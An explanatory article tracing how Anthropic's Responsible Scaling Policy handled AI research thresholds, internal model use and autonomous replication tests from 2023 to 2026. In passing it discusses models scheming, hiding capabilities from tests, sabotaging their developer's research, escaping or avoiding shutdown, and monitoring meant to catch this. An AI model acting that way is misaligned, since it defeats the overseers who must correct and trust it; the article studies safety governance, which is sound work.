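# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: AI Research Thresholds and the Coverage of Internally Used Models

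## What is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and which versions matter here?

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a public document that sets out how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, will manage catastrophic risks from those models as they grow more capable. The first version took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), and the company has replaced it eight times since. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic (2026) still described it that way when announcing the third major version. The company addresses its legal duties, such as those under California's AI safety law SB 53, in separate documents.

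The policy uses "catastrophic" in a narrow sense. In 2023 Anthropic used it for devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that could not have happened without it. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026 and published as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), drops the figures and uses the word for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Other policies cover bias, misinformation and everyday abuse of Anthropic's products.

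### If a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place

Under the original 2023 policy, if a model can do some specified dangerous thing, Anthropic must have matching safeguards in place before it trains further or lets people use the model. The company committed to pause scaling, or hold back new models, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. "Scaling" meant any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms. The idea for the policy came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and ARC Evals, the testing organisation now called METR, which also advised on the text.

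A promise in this form lets people agree on what should happen when dangerous models arrive, even if they disagree about when that will be. It also depends heavily on the tests, because a safeguard triggered by detecting an ability never comes into force if the tests miss that ability.

The promise has been less binding on Anthropic since version 3.0. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

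In 2023 Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological material. Each level adds stricter measures to those below it. ASL-1 was for systems that clearly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018. ASL-2, where Anthropic placed Claude 2, was for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but don't raise the risk much, because they are too unreliable or add too little to what a search engine offers. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that had low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic proposed to detect those autonomous abilities with a test of early self-replication.

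Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover existing pathogens, ASL-4 and above concerned systems that nobody had built. Anthropic therefore undertook to define each level before it trained any model at the level below, so it would define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. The policy first mentioned AI research in its tentative description of ASL-4. It suggested that a model might belong at that level if its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone who copies them has the model) would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". That passage was about theft, and version 2.0 added the concern that such a model could advance AI faster than Anthropic could assess the risks.

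In version 1.0, "ASL-3" referred mainly to a set of safeguards, but Anthropic also allowed the phrase "an ASL-3 model". Since version 2.0, the term has referred only to safeguards.

### Possessing a model and using it

Version 1.0 distinguished containment risks, which come from merely possessing a powerful model, from deployment risks, which come from actively using it. Containment risks included the possibility that a thief might copy the weights and use them to produce weapons, or that the model might escape by itself during internal use. Deployment risks included misuse by malicious or compromised people within Anthropic, as well as harm done by customers. Containment measures determined when the company could train a model or continue training it, and deployment measures determined when it could use the model.

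The policy has covered internal use since its first version in 2023. That version's summary of the levels lists deployment measures under the heading "Required for internal/external use", and its ASL-3 deployment measures applied to any output from an ASL-3 model, inside or outside the company. Later versions changed what Anthropic had to do about internal use.

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) turned the two classes of risk into two kinds of standard. A Security Standard protects a model, above all its weights, from theft and unauthorised access. A Deployment Standard is meant to keep use of the model safe, and Anthropic specified that this covers use by its employees as well as its customers. ASL-3 was therefore split into the ASL-3 Security Standard and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, and a model could need one without the other.

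The Security Standard does not fully match the 2023 idea of containment risk. One of the two examples of that risk in 2023 was a model escaping during internal use, but Anthropic defines the Security Standard as protection against malicious actors, a description that poorly fits a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic seems to have noticed this gap, since it said it would refine how it handles the risk of an AI system subverting its operators' goals. It also expected to require an affirmative case for models that could automate AI research. This would be a written argument, with evidence, that Anthropic had reduced the risk from a model pursuing misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

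### Thresholds, required safeguards and effective compute

Version 2.0 introduced two terms that recur throughout the policy's later history. A capability threshold is a level of ability, stated in advance, at which a model requires stronger safeguards. The required safeguards are the standards that Anthropic's protections must meet once a model reaches that threshold.

A model reaches the weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model would be dangerous if a customer misused it or someone stole its weights, so Anthropic required both ASL-3 standards, for deployment and security. For the new AI research threshold, Anthropic required at least the ASL-3 Security Standard and expected to require more later.

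Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had reached it. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it could not do that either, it would replace the model in public use with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any equally or more capable model until the Security Standard was in place.

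Anthropic decides when to test again using effective compute, a measure of how far a model has advanced since the last round of testing. It combines the computation used in training with algorithmic efficiency, because better methods get more out of the same hardware. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have after training with K times the computation, effective compute has risen by a factor of K, however the improvement came about. In Anthropic's example from version 3.4, three times the computation multiplied by a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency gives a ninefold increase in effective compute.

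In 2023 Anthropic promised to test its models for the next safety level's capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. It intended the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute. If a model narrowly missed triggering a test, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next one and still leave a 1.5-fold margin before the danger point. In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the fourfold interval, lengthened the three-month interval to six months, and dropped the buffer on the grounds that the science of evaluation could not support so precise a figure. It admitted at the time that it had finished its latest tests three days late and had not explicitly designed those in one domain to establish the buffer.

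### Why AI research and internal use go together

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems, whether or not the company ever releases it. Examples include an engineer writing code with an unreleased model and a research pipeline running one unattended.

An AI developer has its newest model before anyone else does, and its main business is AI research. The first model able to do a large share of that research will therefore probably do it inside the company that built it, before customers get access, if they ever do. Safeguards that began at public release would come too late. A model that helps with research may also influence how the company trains the next model, and the evidence people use to judge whether either is safe. In version 3.4, Anthropic treats systems used heavily within major AI companies as the most likely near-term setting for this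 kind of sabotage. It also commits to covering any internal model it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" in its Risk Reports, the periodic public assessments introduced in version 3.0.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed two successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model, and its researchers were already using the stronger one to write software and automate engineering work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that on 10 November Anthropic stated in a share-offering document that it had met the threshold, based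 on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for legal "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. The limits were one of his five principles for legislation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic's own first step is a restriction on internal use: it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

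### Who decides

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member who oversees how the company carries out the policy and makes judgement calls where its wording is unclear. The Board of Directors approves changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body. The Trust also receives the company's risk assessments.

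The same two people apply the rules to particular models. Under version 2.0, they made the final decision on whether a model was safely below a threshold, and they had to share a decision to deploy it with the Board and the Trust before deploying. Under version 3.4, they approve each Risk Report and then share it with both bodies. The Board and the Trust must give their own approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

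This leaves much to the discretion of the company's leaders, who draft the rules, interpret them and decide individual cases. The checks on that power are the Board's vote, the public change log and an outside review about once a year. The reviewer examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

### The versions

Anthropic kept the first version in place for almost thirteen months, but in 2026 it issued five versions in less than five months. The table shows the change most relevant to AI research or internal use for each entry on Anthropic's list. Version 3.4 was the latest on that list in mid-November 2026.

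| Version | In force from | What changed for AI research or internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Made early signs of autonomous replication a trigger for ASL-3; applied deployment measures to internal as well as external use; mentioned AI research only in the sketch of ASL-4 |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Turned the replication trigger into a checkpoint for further testing; added the first AI research threshold; at ASL-3, asked for access controls and monitoring of internal use in place of intensive red-teaming (expert attempts to make a model misbehave) |
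| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold into two, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, with more detail on the safeguards for each |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Left the AI research thresholds alone; excluded sophisticated insiders in general from the ASL-3 Security Standard, where earlier versions had excluded only those working for a state |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy, including the AI research threshold; introduced Risk Reports |
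| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Specified that the threshold refers to a doubled rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubled productivity of researchers |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Left the threshold alone; allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Left the threshold alone; adjusted the rules for reporting on single models between Risk Reports |
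| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again; required unredacted Risk Reports to go to at least 200 employees, where the rule had been all staff with regular clearance |

Versions 2.0, 2.1, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4 matter most for the AI research threshold. For internal use, version 1.0 matters as much as any of them, because it is the baseline for judging the later rules. Anthropic's own descriptions don't always show how much a revision matters. The company called version 2.1 a set of "minor updates", although that version split the AI research threshold in two. It described version 3.1 as a clarification with little effect on substance, but the two readings Anthropic was choosing between set quite different bars, because researchers can become twice as productive without AI progress becoming twice as fast.

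## Why did autonomous replication stop being a trigger?

Under the 2023 policy, certain autonomous abilities could put a model at ASL-3. They mattered mainly because of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the ability of a model to acquire resources, copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic set the bar at early signs of ARA rather than the full ability, and described a test for those signs that it developed in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals.

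### The 2023 test

Anthropic wanted tasks that were simpler than real replication but drew on the same skills: gathering resources (by fraud, for instance), navigating computer systems, carrying out a coherent plan and avoiding shutdown. Each task had to take a competent but not world-class expert roughly 2 to 8 hours. Anthropic listed five placeholder examples in case it had to test a model immediately, and expected to change them substantially. Three were exercises in computer fraud or intrusion, one involved giving an open language model a hidden flaw, and one was an ordinary programming job, adding a feature to open-source software.

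The model had up to ten tries at each of five tasks, and one success counted as a pass. Each try had a computation budget of about $1,000, which Anthropic took to be roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's work, so a full run could use up to $50,000. The model met the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks, which meant three of the five. It also met the threshold if it could reach that score after extra work, such as fine-tuning or better tools, that cost less than 1% of its original training.

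Anthropic tried to make sure that a model would fail the tests only if it lacked the ability to pass them. It planned to train the test model to use computers well and to comply with requests, so that testers would not mistake a refusal for inability. Someone also had to read the records of its attempts and check whether it had failed for a silly reason, such as getting stuck in a loop.

The test is much easier to pass than it sounds, because a model needs only one success in ten tries to pass a task. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent. It fails all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it has about a 65% chance of passing the task. If all five tasks are equally hard for it, its chance of passing at least three is about 77%.

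| Chance of success on each try | Chance of passing a task | Chance of passing at least three of five |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

These figures are idealised, since real tasks differ in difficulty and a model that fails once will often fail the same way again. But a model that fails nine times out of ten would probably have met the threshold, even though it would be very bad at replicating itself. If replication took five steps in a row, each with that failure rate and no retries, the model would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts.

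Anthropic wanted the test to trigger this early. It reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate can probably be improved to a much higher one without much trouble, and it chose the 50% mark to help provide the safety buffer that version 1.0 required. The test conditions were also easy. Some tasks included a funded cloud account or nearly undefended target machines, and nobody would try to stop the model, which Anthropic said limited the risk significantly.

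### What meeting the threshold would have triggered

If the ASL-3 containment measures were ready, Anthropic had to activate them before it continued training. If they were not, it had to pause training and find out how dangerous the model was. There were then three possibilities:

- The test had been too cautious and the model was nowhere near ASL-3 risk. Anthropic would write new tests, amend the policy and carry on.
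- The model was close to ASL-3 risk. Training would stay paused until the containment measures were in place.
- The model had already passed the danger point. Anthropic would lock down access to the weights at once, and its executives would decide whether to delete them.

So the old trigger was only partly automatic. Anthropic had to pause training if the safeguards were missing, but it could still decide that the trigger was a false alarm. It would then have had to change the policy openly before resuming training.

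ASL-3 containment consisted mainly of security against thieves, even though the test was about self-replication, because Anthropic did not expect a model at this level to escape by itself. It thought such a model would be unlikely to survive in the real world or to get past even simple measures to stop it stealing its own weights. If someone else stole the model, however, they could turn it into a weapon, which Anthropic called a significant risk. There was also a small risk that later improvements in technique would enable a stolen model to survive and spread.

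Anthropic placed early signs of autonomous replication at ASL-3. Its tentative sketch of ASL-4 described a model that could replicate in the outside world, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it.

### The trigger becomes a checkpoint

In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the range of 2 to 8 hours but changed the kind of task and the consequence of success. The new autonomy checkpoint was the ability to do, without help, a wide range of advanced software engineering tasks that would take an expert that long. Anthropic chose tasks that might be precursors either to automated AI research or to full replication. Its example of full replication was systems that earn their own money and spend it on running copies of themselves, in large operations that are hard to shut down. The definition no longer included fraud or intrusion.

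The checkpoint did not itself require a higher standard. Anthropic made five promises about what it would do on reaching it:

- It would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 Security Standard by then, as an intermediate goal.
- It would publish an update on its progress at around that time.
- It would specify in more detail the safeguards required at its new AI research threshold.
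- It would update its list of capability thresholds to take account of further risks.
- It would test for the full AI research threshold, and for any of those further risks.

Only the first commitment is about having stronger protection in place. It requires Anthropic only to aim for the standard, and coming close is enough. Under the 2023 policy, the company would have had to stop training if the warning was accurate and it lacked the containment measures. Under version 2.0, it could reach the checkpoint, miss the security goal and continue training without breaking its commitment.

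The checkpoint did have an indirect effect. Anthropic could treat a model's failure to reach it as enough to rule out the AI research threshold. Once a model passed it, Anthropic needed other evidence that the model was below the threshold, or had to apply the ASL-3 Security Standard.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic explained briefly in the changelog that it had adopted the original trigger so that it would have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that autonomous replication abilities, at the levels it had first considered, "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard".

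The changelog states this conclusion without the analysis behind it, but the 2023 text contains a fair part of the argument. If a model at this level can't survive by itself, the case for expensive security depends on what a thief could do with it. The most serious possibility is weapons, and the policy had a separate trigger for models that help with those. For a model that qualified through autonomy alone, the remaining risk is mostly the small one that a thief later makes it good enough to spread. One could reasonably think that this doesn't justify ASL-3 security. But Anthropic had named that risk in 2023 as one of its reasons for the security measures, and in 2024 it did not say why it had changed its mind.

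In March 2024, outside researchers Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues criticised the old threshold in *Responsible Scaling*, which compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance. They complained that the 50% boundary was hard to translate into "societal risk", the risk of single events that kill many people. Other industries set limits on this risk. In one survey, the maximum tolerated frequency of events with at least 1,000 deaths ranged from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. Nobody knows how to convert three passes out of five into a frequency of this kind.

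This supports Anthropic's admission that it had picked the trigger before it understood the threat, but it does not support the remedy Anthropic chose. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted the company to define its thresholds in terms of absolute risk, and thought the thresholds should probably be lower. Anthropic instead required a more advanced capability to trigger the first compulsory upgrade on the autonomy route, and the new threshold was no easier to express as a number of deaths per year.

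Dropping the trigger did not release any model from stricter standards, because the ASL-2 standards still applied to all of Anthropic's models when version 2.0 took effect. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its latest evaluations without updating the policy, although one reading of an ambiguous passage required an update. It believed that the replacements were a better measure of work that takes an expert 2 to 8 hours.

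### The objections on LessWrong

The announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, also appeared on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers. One commenter found it unsettling that Anthropic had substantially changed the ASL-3 threshold without explaining why. The commenter considered the ability to self-replicate already concerning and the ability to do AI research potentially catastrophic, and questioned why Anthropic should wait for the second before it had to act.

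The complaint about the explanation is fair, or nearly so. Anthropic did give a reason, but readers could not check it.

The commenter also wrote that Anthropic no longer committed to any particular action at the checkpoint. This is overstated, because further testing, a public update and a revised list of thresholds are all actions. But the commenter was right about the most burdensome actions, since reaching the checkpoint did not oblige Anthropic to pause training, hold back a model or finish its security work.

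The question about waiting is harder to settle because it depends on what a threshold is for. If ASL-3 security should begin when a stolen model would be dangerous, Anthropic's position makes sense, since a model that can complete an afternoon's programming is of little use to someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. If it should begin early enough to leave time for mistakes, the old trigger had an advantage, because security takes a long time to build, tests can miss abilities, and the next compulsory step on this route was now the automation of an entry-level researcher's entire job. Another LessWrong commenter wished in 2025 that Anthropic had put its first AI research threshold at the checkpoint, so that the company would have had some practice at applying its policy before it faced models that could replace remote workers in unlimited numbers.

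Commenters also argued about objectivity. The first commenter had accused Anthropic of abandoning evaluations it had specified in advance, but withdrew the charge after another user pointed out that the old policy had not fully specified them either. The commenter still maintained that the old rule at least aimed at a definite condition, which was that a model passed half of the tasks. This seems right for autonomy. The five tasks were placeholders, but anyone could have counted the passes, and there is no comparable count for "a wide range" of software engineering tasks.

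Version 2.0 also barely covered models escaping or scheming. (A model schemes when it pursues its real aims while hiding them from the people in charge of it.) Anthropic postponed both its work on systems that subvert their operators' goals and the affirmative case. A model that had passed the checkpoint but not the threshold could be good at programming and have access to the company's systems, but the policy contained no requirement aimed at its escape.

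The old trigger would have filled little of this gap. The 2023 test measured whether a model trained to be compliant could carry out certain tasks when told to, not whether it would try them unprompted. The main safeguards that followed were defences against theft. The 2023 rules did include one measure aimed at the model's own behaviour, monitoring internal logs for unexpected attempts to act in the real world, but Anthropic relied mostly on its belief that a model at this level could not get far with such attempts.

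In hindsight, a more serious loss was at the level above, ASL-4. The sketch of that level had at least described a model that could replicate in the real world, but Anthropic did not turn that description into a threshold in version 2.0. It also left replication off its list of abilities needing further investigation, which contained only cyber operations, and instead mentioned replication as an example of something that "may warrant similar attention".

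### What happened to the checkpoint

Five months later, in version 2.1, Anthropic kept the definition of the checkpoint but reduced the five promises to three. It would still aim for the ASL-3 Security Standard, share an update and begin testing for the full thresholds. It dropped the promises to specify the research safeguards and update the list of thresholds, which the changelog does not mention.

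Dropping the promise about safeguards did little harm, because Anthropic set out those safeguards in more detail in the same version. The other promise mattered more for replication, because reaching the checkpoint would have obliged Anthropic to revise its list of thresholds with further risks in mind. Anthropic replaced it with a general commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of required safeguards. That commitment covers replication too, but it applies only when Anthropic upgrades its safeguards, however autonomous the models have become.

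No later version seems to have restored a replication threshold. Anthropic's updates page summarises every revision up to version 3.4, and none of the summaries mentions one. The closest successor may be version 3.0's threshold for high-stakes sabotage. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic must describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring practices at that threshold. The sabotage threshold addresses some of the same fear, that a model might act against the people running it, but a model can commit sabotage without copying itself.

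Anthropic also doesn't announce on that page that a model has reached the checkpoint. The best evidence comes from its system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes two tests for the checkpoint. In the first, the model had to write an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic's limit was success in 20% of trials, and Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46, or about 33%. Anthropic concluded that this test could no longer rule out the ability.

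The second test used 42 difficult problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in published software. The limit was solving more than half of them on average, and Opus 4 averaged 16.6. Anthropic did not declare that the model had reached the checkpoint, but it was already running its tests for the next threshold, one of the steps it had promised to take once a model reached the checkpoint.

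By the time of the Claude Opus 4.5 card in November 2025, the software problems were Anthropic's only remaining checkpoint test. The model solved 21 of 45, two short of a majority. Yet its scores on the tests for the higher AI research threshold had roughly reached the level below which Anthropic could easily rule that threshold out. A model that falls short of the checkpoint shouldn't be near the limit of the tests for the stage beyond it, so at least one set of tests was a poor guide. The security goal no longer depended on whether the model had reached the checkpoint, because Anthropic released Opus 4.5 under the ASL-3 Standard.

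## What did the 2024 and 2025 versions set as AI research thresholds?

After Anthropic reduced autonomous replication to a checkpoint, AI research became the only autonomous ability that could by itself require stronger safeguards. Anthropic set the AI research threshold in October 2024 and split it in March 2025, but the idea dates from the first version of the policy.

### The 2023 sketch

In its tentative description of ASL-4, Anthropic listed "Autonomous AI research" alongside real-world replication and misuse serious enough to make AI the main source of national security risk in some field. It defined the research ability by how much stolen weights would boost a malicious AI programme, for instance by making the programme much more likely to build a system that met another ASL-4 criterion within a given time.

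Anthropic wanted safeguards that would make stealing the model's weights prohibitively expensive, even for a state with help from the model itself and a significant number of Anthropic's employees. Automated systems should check all internal and external use for attempts to copy out the weights or tamper with training, and outside auditors should verify the arrangements. Anthropic also wanted safety research to have advanced far enough to support an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a catastrophe. It warned that all of this was an early guess.

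### One threshold with two ways to reach it

By October 2024, Anthropic was more concerned that AI might advance faster than the company could assess the risks. Version 2.0 contained a single AI research threshold, which a model would reach if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". A model would also reach it by making effective compute grow dramatically faster. Anthropic also thought the threshold might give early warning that AI could automate research in other fields.

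The first alternative describes a job. "Remote-only" excludes work that requires physical presence, and "entry-level" means no seniority is required, but "fully" is a strict condition. If a model could do nine tenths of a junior researcher's work almost instantly and left the rest to a person, that person could in principle get through ten times as much work, yet the model would still be below the threshold.

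Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) made the threshold sound lower, describing it as the ability to independently carry out complex AI research tasks that typically require human expertise. A model could probably do that long before it could take over anyone's whole job.

The second alternative concerns the pace of the whole field. Anthropic would treat it as met if it observed or projected a year in which the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

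### Where the thousandfold figure comes from

To turn this into a number, Anthropic needed the average growth rate for 2018 to 2024. It estimated the rate by multiplying three factors:

- **Training computation, 4.2-fold a year.** This is the growth in the computing power that developers used to train frontier models.
- **Algorithmic efficiency, 2.8-fold a year.** Better methods for language models got more out of the same computing power, as if developers had used 2.8 times as much each year.
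- **Post-training enhancements, 3-fold a year.** These are gains from work after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and tools.

Anthropic cited analyses by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, for the first two. The third was Anthropic's own informal estimate. The product of all three is 4.2 × 2.8 × 3 = 35.28, or about 35-fold a year. Two years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 35² = 1,225. Anthropic rounded this to about 1,000, so the threshold is a thousandfold increase within one year.

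Growth of this kind compounds, so doubling the pace takes the yearly figure from 35 to 1,225 (35 × 35), not 70. A year of 70-fold growth would contain only about 1.2 years of progress at the old rate. Rounding 1,225 down to 1,000 hardly matters, because a thousandfold increase is about 1.94 years of progress, roughly three weeks short of two years.

The informal factor matters much more because the calculation squares it. If post-training work contributed a factor of two each year, the threshold would fall to about 550-fold, while a factor of four would put it at about 2,200-fold. In the same document, Anthropic scheduled some of its model tests by the calendar because it had no metric for the effect of post-training improvements. It therefore had to guess at that effect to include it in the threshold, and anyone checking whether the field had crossed the threshold would also have to guess.

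The threshold is officially an ability to cause acceleration, but Anthropic's specific test is whether the growth has happened or is coming. Under a literal reading, a surge of spending on computer chips could meet this test even if no model did any research. Anthropic would presumably have used its judgement in such a case.

Faster growth in effective compute would leave Anthropic less time between rounds of tests. Tests were due after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and Anthropic hoped to finish each round in about a month. If effective compute grew 35-fold a year, a fourfold rise would take a little under five months. If it grew a thousandfold a year, a fourfold rise would take about ten weeks, so the company would spend nearly half its time testing and would have to decide on new safeguards in the time left.

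### The split into AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5

In version 2.1, Anthropic made each alternative a threshold of its own. The definitions barely changed, but the safeguards did.

| Threshold in version 2.1 | Wording in version 2.0 | Wording in version 2.1 | Safeguards in version 2.0 | Safeguards in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI R&D-4 | "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", as judged by representative tasks | The same ability, with no mention of representative tasks | At least the ASL-3 Security Standard; Anthropic expected to require higher security and an affirmative case | The ASL-3 Security Standard and an affirmative case |
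| AI R&D-5 | "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning about 1,000-fold in a year | Unchanged | As above, with higher security expected "especially" here | At least the ASL-4 Security Standard, and possibly more; Anthropic expected to require an affirmative case |

In 2024, Anthropic only expected to require an affirmative case for AI R&D-4. In 2025, it promised to write one covering the most immediate and relevant risks from misaligned goals, evidence about the model's capabilities and alignment, protections such as monitoring, and its overall reasoning.

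The revision dropped two phrases from the 2024 text, which had called for a "strong" case, "made with accountability for both the reasoning and implementation". These losses are small compared with the gain of a definite promise, although "accountability" might have meant that a named person had to answer for the case if it was wrong.

In 2024, Anthropic required at least the ASL-3 Security Standard for a model that reached the threshold in either way. It expected such a model to need protection against theft by states, and said publicly that the standard might be "ASL-4 or higher". Five months later, it made that expectation a requirement for AI R&D-5 by raising the minimum to the ASL-4 Security Standard. For AI R&D-4, which covers a model that could replace a junior researcher, it kept the minimum at ASL-3 and dropped the expectation of stronger security.

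Whether this was a loosening depends on how much weight one gives to Anthropic's earlier expectation. Anthropic never promised more than ASL-3 security for such a model, so it withdrew no commitment. But it had also promised to specify the safeguards later, and a reader in 2024 could reasonably have supposed that they would match what Anthropic expected. In the changelog, Anthropic accurately described the revision as providing "additional detail" on the safeguards, but it didn't say that those for AI R&D-4 were weaker than readers might have thought.

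The stricter requirement for AI R&D-5 had a practical weakness because the ASL-4 Security Standard did not yet exist. Anthropic described the standard only as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. In its 2023 sketch, Anthropic had thought such security would probably need new research and several years of planning. It could have much less notice before a model reached AI R&D-5, because that threshold depends on growth over a single year.

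Anthropic could also lower the safeguards at any threshold if another developer had passed that threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic might then relax its own requirements because its models would add little to the risk, but it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. This provision had been in the policy since version 2.0. Version 1.0 had envisaged substantially loosening the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The newer provision is especially relevant to AI R&D-5, since a rival's model could cause the thousandfold increase in effective training compute within a year that defines the threshold.

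### Why AI R&D-4 calls for ASL-3 security

The threshold numbers confused even attentive readers because they matched the ASL numbers for weapons but not for AI research. CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) required both ASL-3 standards, and Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require both ASL-4 standards. AI R&D-4, however, required ASL-3 security, and AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security.

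Anthropic didn't explain the numbering in the policy. The most likely explanation is that the 4 in AI R&D-4 marks a stage of capability beyond the one ASL-3 was designed for. When Anthropic introduced version 2.1, it said the update clarified which thresholds would need safeguards "beyond our current ASL-3 standards". AI R&D-4 fits that description because it requires an affirmative case, which neither ASL-3 standard includes. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) also referred to "our ASL-4 AI R&D capability threshold". The number matches the 2023 sketch too, which placed autonomous AI research at ASL-4.

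The label "ASL-4 threshold" is misleading because readers will naturally expect it to mean ASL-4 security. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic's leading model already had from May 2025, when the company began applying ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. If the next model crossed the threshold, the only new obligation would be to write the affirmative case.

ASL-3 security would then have to suffice for every model between AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, which could be a wide range. The ASL-3 Security Standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic justified this exclusion by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase such a programme's ability to do harm. That is plausible for a model that helps amateurs with weapons, since a state already has experts. It is much less plausible for a model that can do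 a junior AI researcher's job, because a state could run many copies to speed up its own AI programme.

In May 2025, Anthropic released version 2.2, which narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard's coverage of insiders. Anthropic defended the change in the changelog, writing that the dangers it had in mind at AI R&D-4 involved AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company on their own initiative, and generally did not depend on stolen weights.

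This reverses Anthropic's position in 2023, when it defined the ability entirely by the value of stolen weights. It also makes the safeguards at AI R&D-4 look oddly chosen. If theft is a secondary danger, the one required standard mainly guards against the lesser threat, leaving the greater one almost entirely to the affirmative case. The 2023 concern also still applied, because a model that can sabotage its developer's research can also do useful research for whoever steals it. Anthropic did not explain why it now gave this concern less weight.

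### Why neither threshold requires a Deployment Standard

The AI research thresholds require only a Security Standard, whereas the first weapons threshold also requires a Deployment Standard. Yet a Deployment Standard would cover the company's own staff as well as outside users, and staff would be the first to use an automated researcher.

The difference comes from who Anthropic expected to cause the harm. With weapons, the danger is a person who asks the model for help. To meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, Anthropic therefore has to show that its protections withstand persistent attempts to misuse the relevant ability. It trains the model to refuse, watches for suspicious requests and fixes weaknesses quickly. These measures do little if the model itself is pursuing the wrong goal while its user asks for something harmless. The affirmative case suits that problem better, because Anthropic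 can include monitoring and other protections in its evidence.

This reasoning leaves out people who misuse an automated researcher. A customer could direct one to build a dangerous AI system, or an employee could secretly use the company's own for private ends. The affirmative case doesn't have to address either risk, because it concerns models with misaligned goals, and a perfectly obedient model could be misused in both ways. A model this capable would probably also have crossed the first weapons threshold and so be under the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. But that would only oblige Anthropic to prevent misuse for weapons, and nothing in version 2.1 required stronger protection against misuse of a model's AI research abilities.

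### The promise to define the next level in advance

In version 2.1, Anthropic also dropped its 2023 promise to define each safety level before training a model at the level below, which affected every threshold. The promise had covered both the dangerous abilities and the "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model was approaching them. Anthropic expected the tests for ASL-4 to be hard to design, partly because a misaligned model might be aware enough to hide what it could do.

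The promise was meant to ensure that Anthropic always had rules for its next model without having to write rules for every future model at once. Setting the next threshold early also has a benefit that Anthropic didn't mention: the company does it before it has a finished, valuable model that exceeds the threshold.

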